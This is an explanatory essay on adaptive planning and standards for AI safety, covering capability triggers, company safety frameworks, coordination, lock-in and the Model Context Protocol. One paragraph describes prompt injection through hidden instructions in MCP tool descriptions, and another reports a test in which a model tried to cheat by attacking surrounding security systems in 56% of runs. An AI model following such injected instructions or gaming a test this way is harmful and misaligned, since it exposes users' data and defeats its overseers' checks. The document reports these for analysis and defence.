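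The company can draw up a similar plan for Design A. It already knows the tipping point from scenario discovery. The design tends to fail when its text reveals fewer than 60% of serious faults and agents work for more than eight hours between reviews. The signpost could be the share of planted faults that a monitor catches from the text alone. If the share falls to 75%, the company starts building checks on the agents' actions. If it falls to 60% before the checks are ready, the company makes agents stop for review every four hours. Customers will dislike the stops, but the company can introduce them in a day, so it can set that trigger much closer to the point of failure.

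### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's planners use the same approach against tidal floods. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects the city together with walls and embankments upstream and downstream. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years of monitoring, explains that the agency can respond to new evidence by moving a deadline earlier or later or switching to another pathway. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes the agency made.

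| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace the present barrier arrangement | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

Sea level in the estuary rose by an average of 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The planners had expected roughly this, so the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) gives no reason to change the 2070 date. But the operators were closing the barrier more often, which suggested raising the upstream defences sooner so that the gates could stay open on more tides.

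Other changes came from better estimates of how long the work takes, which can move a trigger even when the tipping point stays the same. The agency brought the decision about the barrier forward by ten years to leave time for planning and approval. It also found that planning the downstream work would take 10 to 15 years instead of five. The deadline for that work is still 2040, so the latest safe date to start planning has moved from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030.

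The agency originally favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. The review found that the options had become much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency kept them all open and will reassess them by 2030.

The 2070 date may also be wrong. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that London might have to replace the barrier between 2050 and 2060, according to a Russian news summary, 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*. Unnamed officials said that heavy use had worn out the gates quickly and made them harder to repair. Operators had closed them more than 220 times since 1983 and expected to close them 50 times a year by 2035. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, a decision in 2040 would leave 10 to 20 years to build a replacement instead of 30. A planner watching only the sea level would have seen nothing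 unusual, since the sea had risen about as fast as predicted.

### How early the trigger must come

The Thames planners count in decades, and an AI company may have only months. Suppose a capability doubles every *D* months, the company needs *L* months to replace a safeguard, and it learns the results of its tests *M* months late. To finish in time, it has to start when the measured capability reaches

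critical level × 2^(−(*L* + *M*)/*D*)

If capability doubles every four months and replacing a safeguard takes twelve months, capability will double three times during the replacement, so the company has to set the trigger at one eighth of the critical level. If measurements arrive four months late, capability doubles once more and the trigger has to be one sixteenth. For example, if a safeguard stops working once agents can complete tasks that would take a person 40 hours, the company has to start replacing it when the measured level is 5-hour tasks, or 2.5-hour tasks with the delay.

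The four-month figure comes from METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. For METR's stricter version, based on tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months, and the AI Futures Project gives 4 to 4.5. These estimates agree well, but they are not independent, because they rely heavily on METR's measurements. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had inflated some recent results, lowering them by up to 20%, or a little over a month of progress at this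 pace.

| Doubling time | Trigger with no measurement delay | Trigger with a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6% of the critical level | 2% |
| 4 months | 12.5% | 6% |
| 7 months | 30% | 21% |

A company that starts work on a safeguard at 5 hours because it expects four-month doublings will finish about three months late if the doubling time is actually 89 days. If the doubling time is actually seven months, the company will finish nine months early and will have spent the money sooner than it needed to. When a late safeguard could let through serious harm, the company should plan for a doubling time near the short end of the range.

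METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and the ability to defeat a particular safeguard may grow at a different rate. Abilities rise in steps as new models are released. One model might manage 4-hour tasks and its successor 9-hour tasks, which would leave less than nine months before the 40-hour level instead of twelve.

The calculation sometimes shows that the trigger has already passed. METR estimated the horizon of the Mythos preview at 16 hours or more in 2026, far above the 5-hour trigger and only about five months from the 40-hour level. Marchau and colleagues say adaptive plans work best when the next action takes little time compared with the pace of change, and a twelve-month replacement is too slow for that. The company can do some of the work now, and if this shortens the replacement from twelve months to four, the trigger rises from one eighth of the critical level to one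 half.

Unlike the Thames planners, an AI developer can also stop its own models from becoming more capable while it catches up. A pause takes effect almost at once, so its trigger can be close to the critical level. But a pause doesn't stop rivals, and it works only if the developer is willing to use it.

### Safety frameworks tested in 2026

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that specify levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. These frameworks are effectively adaptive plans, in which the capability tests are signposts, the levels are triggers, and the safeguards are the next actions. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits them with clear triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards.

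Anthropic weakened one of those commitments in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and the policy now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under such a policy, a company's response to reaching a trigger depends partly on how close its rivals are, and they are likely to be closest when the pressure to continue is greatest.

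Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help, or carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

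OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now required automated monitoring of its most capable models whenever they used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it covered.

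The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities.

The framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did. The company treated "cannot rule out" as enough to act on, so it began tightening its controls 25 days before it confirmed the result. This is a sensible way to reduce measurement delay.

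The warning still came late. OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High", the level below Critical, in February, which gave it about six months' warning before the August announcement. A safeguard that took a year to build would have been half finished by then. The company had to hold back training while it rebuilt its security, and a significant number of research tasks were still paused on 18 August.

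The break-in at Hugging Face also happened when OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and it did not involve Astra. OpenAI's most thorough monitoring had covered the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test that used tools. OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down, so the framework's triggers explain only part of that decision. The company has since said it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

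Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence about Astra's safeguards on trust, because OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as sufficient. The reported results are encouraging. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

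### When signposts stop working

According to Marchau and colleagues, a signpost has to be timely and reliable. It must leave enough time for the next action, without missing a real change or raising a false alarm. AI benchmarks have had trouble with both requirements.

METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could say only that the Mythos preview had reached at least that level. A company with a 40-hour trigger therefore couldn't reliably tell when a model had reached it. OpenAI had the same problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The score alone showed only that the test was too easy, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training. It built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model against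 a well-protected browser and operating system.

Scores can also rise far faster than a company planned for. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve in full. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. A company that assumed the best score would double every four months would have expected it to reach 10% after about 17 months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, less than six months after the release. ARC Prize measured all these scores itself in comparable tests.

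The same foundation also tested Astra with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context, and Astra's score rose to 99.9%. A trigger at 90% would have fired in only one of the two set-ups. The company should therefore specify the test set-up in advance. For a safety trigger, it should usually choose the strongest set-up that a user or attacker could plausibly build.

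Marchau and colleagues warn against using the outcomes a policy is meant to prevent as signposts, because extreme events are infrequent and trends in them are hard to detect. A company that waits for the number of serious break-ins to rise will learn little before the damage is done. The share of tests in which an agent tries to attack a planted target is a more useful signpost, because the company can run hundreds of tests before anyone gets hurt.

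The company can protect itself by watching several signposts that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and by building a harder test well before a model reaches the maximum score on the current one. It should also decide in advance what to do when it can't read a signpost. For dangerous capabilities, it should probably treat an unreadable result as if it had reached the trigger. This gives the company a reason to keep its tests up to date, but it will cause some false alarms. Mengesha points out that false alarms not only waste effort but also damage the triggers' credibility and create pressure to relax them.

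### Mengesha's coordination gap

Even a company with excellent signposts decides what to do largely by itself. Mengesha argues that safety frameworks focus on preventing harm within one company and leave a "coordination gap" when prevention fails. The frameworks treat each hazard separately, so they lack a clear response when hazards combine, for example when a cyberattack disables the safety controls in a biology laboratory. They also give cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments too little information about how a company would make decisions in a crisis, so these organisations may first discuss the matter during the emergency.

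Mengesha supports this with experiments on climate cooperation, in which players had to contribute enough together to avoid a disaster. When players were unsure where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI companies also disagree about where the danger begins, and each may fail to act because it doubts the others will.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. For example, an AI company might plan to have its cloud provider shut down a runaway agent, while the provider plans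 to wait for a court order. The authority could find this conflict before either company needed to use its plan. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

Nobody has tried this for AI, and Mengesha lists several ways it could go wrong. Companies might file impressive plans that they can't carry out, or influence the choice of scenarios. People might take a filed plan as proof that a company was prepared. A detailed response plan could also help an attacker, although the authority could restrict who sees it. A small trial is still worth running. Mengesha's minimum version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, and even two organisations could discover that their plans conflict.

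Coordination matters particularly when one company's response depends on another's. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. If two companies have such a clause, each could relax its safeguards because it expects the other to do so. They could also use conditional promises to become more cautious. Each could agree to pause if the other does, with an outside body checking that both have stopped.

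### Binding triggers and discretion

Mengesha says companies resist written triggers partly because vagueness leaves them more room to negotiate with regulators and competitors. There are better reasons to resist written triggers than this self-interested one.

The argument for a binding trigger is that managers are badly placed to decide what to do once they reach it. By then they may have a nearly finished model, waiting customers and a rival about to release its own, and they can usually find a reason to distrust the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company had a financial reason to release the abilities that made Astra dangerous. It limited access anyway, but another company might not. A binding rule also lets others, such as outside auditors, rely on the plan.

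The Thames plan has a milder version of the same problem. Setting a deadline for a wall does not provide the money to build it, and UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* records that the plan's advisers asked the government to find long-term funding and to give the plan legal standing in planning decisions.

The argument for discretion is that the people who write a trigger know less than those who later apply it. If the Environment Agency had bound itself to act only on sea level, it would have left the upstream deadline at 2065. An AI company that had bound itself to stop at 10% on ARC-AGI-3 might have halted useful work over puzzles with little connection to danger. Binding rules can also discourage honest measurement, because a company that must stop after a bad result has a reason not to test thoroughly. And if only the more careful companies bind themselves, less careful ones may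 take the lead.

A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose that acting on a real danger saves 100 points after costs, and acting on a false alarm wastes 5. Managers with discretion act on 70% of real dangers and correctly ignore 80% of false alarms, whereas a binding rule makes them act every time. If *q* is the chance that an alarm is real, the binding rule is better when

100 × 0.3 × *q* > 5 × 0.8 × (1 − *q*)

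which is true when *q* is above about 12%. If a false alarm wastes 40 points, *q* has to be above about 52%.

The company should commit in advance to responses that are cheap and easy to undo, such as restricting access or stopping a training run for two weeks, and use its judgement for expensive ones, such as abandoning an architecture. A pause gives it time to find out whether the danger is real. Someone outside the project should have to agree before work resumes, because managers who have reasons to ignore a warning sign have the same reasons to end the pause early.

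The company also needs a way to correct bad triggers. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies combine automatic triggers with reviews every three or six months, and a company could do the same. It could apply stricter triggers immediately but wait six months before applying looser ones, so that managers can't relax a trigger just as a model is about to reach it. Six months is a long delay when capability may double every four, and a badly chosen trigger could hold up harmless work the whole time. An outside reviewer could shorten the delay if the company showed that the signpost was faulty.

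## When to settle on a common standard

A company can set its own triggers, but many of its design choices depend on other companies. Its models have to connect to their software, and buyers want to compare its safety tests with theirs. A common standard makes both easier, but once enough people use it, it can be as hard to replace as a model's architecture. Premature standardisation means fixing a common design or measure before people know enough about what it will need to do. If companies wait too long, though, each will have built something different and will be reluctant to change it.

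### How adoption feeds on itself

Some technologies become more valuable as more people use them. *Path Dependence*, an article in an online encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines use it too. Engineers also improve a technology by learning from its users. Economists call these effects increasing returns to adoption.

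Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed that increasing returns can let chance decide which technology wins. Suppose there are two protocols, P and Q, for connecting AI agents to other software. Developers arrive one at a time in random order, and each has to choose a protocol at once and keep it. Half of them care most about speed and prefer P, while the other half care most about security and prefer Q. If p and q are the numbers of developers already using each protocol, the values might be:

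| Developer | Value of P | Value of Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about speed | 15 + 2p | 10 + 2q |
| Cares about security | 10 + 2p | 15 + 2q |

At first, all developers follow their own tastes. A lead of two users is worth 4 points, less than the 5 points for taste, so it changes nobody's choice. A lead of three is worth 6 points, which outweighs taste. Lock-in therefore occurs if the first three developers happen to care about speed. The fourth will choose P regardless of taste, and so will everyone after that, because P's lead keeps growing.

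Until then, P's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each new developer. On average, one protocol gets three users ahead after nine developers. If P leads by *d* users, its chance of winning is (*d* + 3)/6. That is 50% at the start, 67% if the first developer chooses P, and 83% if the second does too. Once P is three ahead, later developers' tastes no longer affect the outcome.

The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose each user of Q after the tenth would add 4 points instead of 2. P would still win nearly half the time, usually before Q had ten users, so nobody would find out how good Q could have become.

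Correcting the result gets more expensive with time. When P leads by three, a subsidy of just over 1 point would persuade a developer who cares about security to choose Q. When P leads by 20, the subsidy has to be more than 35 points. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of the article, warns that a government trying to keep both technologies in use has very little room for error, because a small subsidy won't revive the loser and a large one will drive out the winner.

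Lock-in is less likely if extra users eventually stop adding value. If only the first two users of each protocol added value, a lead could never be worth more than 4 points, and both protocols would survive. A market can also stay divided when competing products suit different uses. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s, partly because the less efficient one could handle a wider range of cotton.

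The model leaves out several ways to escape lock-in. Its developers can't wait or use both protocols, and Q has no owner who could cut its price to win users. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) includes converters and the use of several systems at once among the ways to make products work together. With a cheap converter between P and Q, users of each protocol would benefit from the other's users, and P's lead would matter much less. The model's developers also ignore what later developers will do, but foresight wouldn't necessarily help, because expecting P to win would give them another reason to choose it.

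### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the arrangement of letters on an English keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, who had rearranged the keys of his typewriter by 1873 because its metal typebars kept jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were developing machines that didn't need this arrangement.

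Touch typing began in the late 1880s on QWERTY machines. Offices then had a reason to buy the keyboard that typists knew, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could rearrange keys more cheaply than typists could retrain, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David concluded that competition "drove the industry prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". As evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which found that retraining typists on a keyboard designed by August Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days.

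Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard. They explained the Navy study's flaws in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in the magazine *Reason*. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, while 18 given more practice on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the study measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first score to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four scores to the average of its last four. Averaging hid much of the QWERTY group's improvement. Dvorak also owned the patent on his keyboard and, according to a later researcher, ran the study himself.

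A test for the US government in the 1950s gave the opposite result. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten similar typists practising on QWERTY.

This test is good evidence against retraining a government office, but it included only 20 people. Because all of them already knew QWERTY, it is weaker evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn. Still, David's case depended on Dvorak's keyboard having a large advantage, and nobody seems to have reliably demonstrated one. In a 1973 study, six typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of retraining.

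QWERTY was also a good choice for the first machines. On an early Remington typewriter, using neighbouring typebars in succession could jam them. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, report from a count of letter pairs that typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have done this 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's arrangement. They conclude that QWERTY was no accident and is a poor example of lock-in to an inferior standard. However, Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, had found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped QWERTY's later development. Both can be true, since people kept using the arrangement long after typewriters had changed.

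Anyone can now change a computer's keyboard layout in software, and Liebowitz and Margolis take the small number who do so as further evidence against Dvorak. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) suggests another explanation. A person who learns a different layout has to set it up again on every borrowed computer, so switching takes continuing effort as well as initial effort. This would discourage people from switching for a small improvement, but probably not for a very large one.

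Laboratory evidence also favours the critics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published in 2009, in which participants never stayed with an inferior product. But a few people in a laboratory can coordinate much more easily than millions of typists and employers.

David's explanation of how a standard becomes entrenched holds up well, but his claim that the standard he studied was the wrong one does not. Anyone who argues that AI companies are trapped in a bad standard should therefore estimate both the cost of switching and how much better the alternative is. If it is only slightly better, staying may be sensible.

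### Excess inertia and excess momentum

People can also stay with an old standard even when they would all be better off with a new one. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call this excess inertia. It can happen when users have to change gradually, because the first to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else.

Suppose each of ten companies gets 1 point a year from every other company that uses the same standard. A new standard would raise this to 1.5 points. If all ten moved together, each would get 13.5 points a year instead of 9. But a company that moves alone gives up 9 points a year and gets nothing until another company follows. It breaks even only once six others have joined, so each company has good reason to let someone else go first.

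Farrell and Saloner also describe excess momentum, in which users adopt a new standard too readily because they ignore the people they leave behind. Once seven of the ten companies have moved, the other three get only 2 points a year each. They may have to follow even if replacing their systems costs more than the seven gained.

A common deadline can overcome inertia if someone has the authority to set it. The managers of ARPANET, the US military research network that preceded the internet, required its computers to switch to a new set of protocols, TCP/IP, on 1 January 1983. No one has equivalent authority over AI developers, but a large buyer or a regulator could set a date for part of the industry. Whoever sets the date should also consider the difficulties for those who will have trouble switching.

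### Television and the internet

In October 1950 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a colour television system from the broadcaster CBS. The system used a spinning wheel of coloured filters and gave a better picture than its main rival at the time. But Americans already owned about ten million black-and-white sets, which couldn't show the new broadcasts even in black and white without an adapter. CBS began colour broadcasts in June 1951 and stopped that October, when the government asked it to suspend production of colour sets because of the Korean War.

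By then engineers from several companies were working on a system whose colour broadcasts would also appear in black and white on existing sets. The FCC approved it in December 1953, and American stations used it until the switch to digital in 2009. In 1950 the FCC had given too much weight to picture quality and too little to the sets people already owned. This mistake was fairly easy to correct because hardly anyone had bought a CBS colour set.

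High-definition television shows the danger of choosing a standard just before a better technology arrives. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, began research in the 1960s, and in 1986 Japan asked other countries to adopt its studio standard. European governments refused and backed their own system, HD-MAC. Both systems were analogue. In June 1990 an American company, General Instrument, proposed a fully digital system to the FCC, which had not yet chosen a standard. The remaining American competitors soon moved to digital too. Europe abandoned HD-MAC in 1993, and the FCC adopted a digital standard in 1996.

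The United States benefited from waiting, but partly by luck. If the FCC had decided in 1989, it would probably have chosen an analogue system, as Japan did. Japan's early choice gave viewers daily high-definition broadcasts from 1991, but it fixed how broadcasters sent the signal while digital video compression was improving quickly.

The official standard for computer networks came too late. The International Organization for Standardization began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) in the late 1970s and published its general model in 1984. Starting in 1990, the US government required federal agencies to specify OSI when they bought new networks. By then universities had been using TCP/IP for years, and it came with popular versions of the Unix operating system. The government relaxed its requirement in 1995, and TCP/IP became the basis of the internet. Some related work survived,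 including the format of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

In his textbook *Computer Networks*, Andrew Tanenbaum credits David Clark, an internet engineer at MIT, with a rule for when to write a standard. Interest in a new subject peaks twice, first when researchers explore it and later when companies invest in it, and people should write the standard between the two peaks. If they start too early, they don't understand the subject well enough and write a bad standard. If they start too late, companies have already invested in different methods and ignore the standard.

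This rule explains OSI's failure well, but it is much easier to apply in hindsight. In AI, the two peaks overlap because companies are investing heavily while research is still moving fast, so there may be no gap for the technology as a whole. The rule is more useful when applied to each part separately. Engineers have connected programs to databases for decades and know much about what such a connection needs, but nobody has comparable experience of measuring whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

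### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Without a common protocol, ten applications and 100 tools could need up to 1,000 connectors, compared with 110 if each application and tool connects to the protocol once. OpenAI and Google both announced support for MCP within six months, although they compete with Anthropic.

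The first version of the protocol had no rules for authorisation, which determines who may use a tool and what they may do with it. Anthropic and the other contributors added some in March 2025 and revised them in June, partly to stop a malicious server from obtaining access that a user had meant to give to another server. The March version also let programs send several requests in one batch, a feature the June version removed. Each version has a date, and an application and a tool agree on a version when they connect. If every tool had needed to switch at once, such changes would have been much slower.

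Anthropic no longer owns the protocol. In December 2025, MCP became one of the founding projects of the new Agentic AI Foundation, along with contributions from OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists the Agentic AI Foundation's top-level members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation reported 97 new members and a governing board chaired by David Nalley.

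Neutral ownership makes it harder for one company to change the protocol for its own benefit, and it may also help competitors work together. In January 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation launched MCP Apps, the protocol's first official extension, which lets tools show interactive displays inside an AI application. The foundation credits the neutral arrangement with making OpenAI and Anthropic's collaboration on the extension possible, but it is assessing its own work, and the two companies had already cooperated on the protocol before the foundation existed. Most of the foundation's top-level members sell AI or cloud services, so the interests of small customers and the public may get less attention.

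The protocol's best-known weakness is that models may follow malicious instructions hidden in the text they receive from tools. A model reads a tool's description before using it, and in April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could hide instructions there. For example, the description of a tool for adding numbers could instruct the model to send the tool a private file. A legitimate tool can create the same risk by returning a web page or an email that contains hidden instructions. Authorisation doesn't prevent this, because the user may have given the model permission to read the file and use the tool. The 2025 versions also made authorisation optional, so two products could both support MCP and offer very different protection.

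Anthropic was probably right to publish MCP early, because it learned what developers needed sooner than if it had waited for a complete set of security rules. But many people built tools before those rules existed, and a new version of MCP doesn't fix tools that nobody maintains. A company should use MCP as a common way to connect tools and add its own protection, such as limits on which tools an agent can use together.

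The protocol also leaves the choice of architecture open. Designs A, B and C could all use the same tools through it, because it standardises only the messages between a model and a tool, not the reasoning behind them. A company could also offer the same tool through another protocol, so it has a reasonable way to switch if a better one appears.

### European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. A system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, for example, but the Act leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. A system that follows these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets the requirements.

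In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, so companies risked having to comply before they knew what the standards would contain. The EU then postponed the duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they would apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

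The postponement gives the standards bodies time to write usable standards, but people who apply for jobs through these systems must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. Companies that prepared for 2026 also spent money earlier than their rivals, which may make them less willing to prepare early next time.

One remedy is to start the duties a fixed time after the standards are ready. The Commission proposed a version of this in November 2025, with final dates in case the standards were never ready. Without those dates, companies that help write the standards could delay the law by working slowly. Legislators can also provide a temporary substitute. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't produce standards, though officials may find the technical work just as hard.

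### Early standards or later ones

Common tests give buyers and regulators evidence they can compare. Suppose one developer reports that its overseers caught 95% of planted faults and another reports 80%. The first may have safer models, or it may have planted easier faults. If both plant the same faults and allow the same review time, a buyer can learn something from the difference.

Early standards can also keep developers from competing by cutting safeguards. If checking agents' actions adds 5% to the cost of running them, a developer that leaves out the checks can charge less. Others may then drop the checks too, even if all of them would prefer to keep them. A common minimum prevents this if someone enforces it. Standard interfaces also strengthen buyers' bargaining position, because a customer whose tools work with several models can threaten to leave.

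The case for waiting is strongest when people don't yet know what to measure or which design will work best. Nuclear power companies, for instance, settled on light-water reactors before they had much experience with the alternatives. If all developers train their models to pass a common test, the models may also share whatever weakness the test misses, and customers who switch between developers will gain little protection. Large companies can afford to send more people to standards meetings, so an early standard may suit their existing products and keep out a better rival.

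A rough calculation illustrates the value of being able to change the standard later. Suppose a suitable standard is worth 10 points a year and an unsuitable one 2. The best candidate today has a 60% chance of being suitable, and in two years everyone will know which candidate is suitable. The totals below cover ten years.

| Choice | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Adopt now and never change | 68 |
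| Wait two years, then adopt the suitable standard | 80 |
| Adopt now and replace it if necessary, at a cost of 10 | 89.6 |
| Adopt now and replace it if necessary, at a cost of 50 | 73.6 |

Adopting a standard now is better than waiting if replacing it means losing fewer than 34 points. But users also have to be willing to replace it. Even if the loss is only 10 points, adopting now is worthwhile only if there is more than a 56% chance that users will switch when they should.

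The calculation assumes that people learn equally fast whether they adopt the standard early or wait. They have more reason to adopt early if they can discover the standard's faults only by using it, as with MCP, and more reason to wait if adoption ends research on the alternatives, as in Arthur's model.

### Tests for a proposed standard

Standardising interfaces, tests and reports before internal designs is usually safer. Developers could agree to report the share of planted faults that overseers catch by any means, along with the test conditions and the date. They could report this for Designs A, B and C. A rule that every model must reason in text would exclude Design B before anyone had compared the results. For the same reason, a proposed common measure of hidden reasoning should come before any common limit on it, provided the measure works for different architectures.

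An interface can still impose a design by accident. For example, requiring the model's full reasoning in text would exclude systems that don't do all their reasoning in text. To check for this, the standard's writers should ask at least two teams with different designs to build working versions. If one team can't, the standard may include an unnecessary requirement. Sometimes regulators exclude a design deliberately because they have decided that they need readable text. They should then say so openly and defend the choice on its merits.

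A standard should have a review date and, where a gap would do little harm, an expiry date. The right interval depends on how fast the subject of the standard changes. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years, so a test of their ability may need a review every few months. A file format can probably go much longer without one. A minimum safety requirement shouldn't expire automatically, because developers could then benefit from blocking its replacement. It is better to keep the old requirement in force until a new one is ready, and to make the responsible body publicly explain any decision to keep or change the requirement.

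Finally, someone should check that users can leave the standard. A company could move one small product to an alternative and record how long the move takes, which records it loses and which customers must change their software. It should also find out whether it can run both standards for a while, whether a converter exists, and whether another company could block the move with a patent or licence. If the trial takes a week, the company can adopt the standard early without much risk. If nobody can complete the trial, the company should treat the standard as a commitment and examine it as carefully as it would an architecture.

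## Past designs fixed before their requirements were known

Long before language models existed, engineers had to commit to designs without knowing the future requirements, and we know how those older cases turned out. In each of the five cases below, the original choice did not meet a later requirement well. Each account covers what people knew, what they chose and why, which requirement came later, what changing the design involved, and whether a better choice was available at the time.

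### Light-water reactors

In the early 1950s engineers knew several ways to build a nuclear reactor but had hardly any experience of using them to supply electricity. Most designs need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more atoms, and a coolant to carry away the heat. Ordinary ("light") water does both jobs, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the uranium fuel has to be enriched. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* explains that a heavy-water reactor doesn't need an enrichment plant, but heavy water is expensive and hard to make. Graphite can also moderate a reactor that runs on natural uranium, though it needs a separate coolant such as carbon dioxide.

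The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, where a reactor has to be compact. The United States already had enrichment plants from its weapons programme, so light water's need for enriched fuel was less of a drawback than in Britain or France. The first full-scale American civil power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, opened in 1957 with a light-water reactor that had begun as a design for an aircraft carrier. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes light water's dominance largely to the Navy's early adoption and development of it. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse also sold several light-water plants at fixed prices that did not cover their costs, which extended the design's lead in experience.

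Power stations on land must protect the people who live nearby, and they don't need a compact reactor. A reactor core continues to produce heat after it shuts down, and a large, compact core can melt within hours if its cooling fails. In 1967 a US government task force reported that molten fuel might break through the containment building, and called for better emergency cooling. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted in 1979. Owners had to add safety equipment to plants that were already running or half built, which was slow and expensive.

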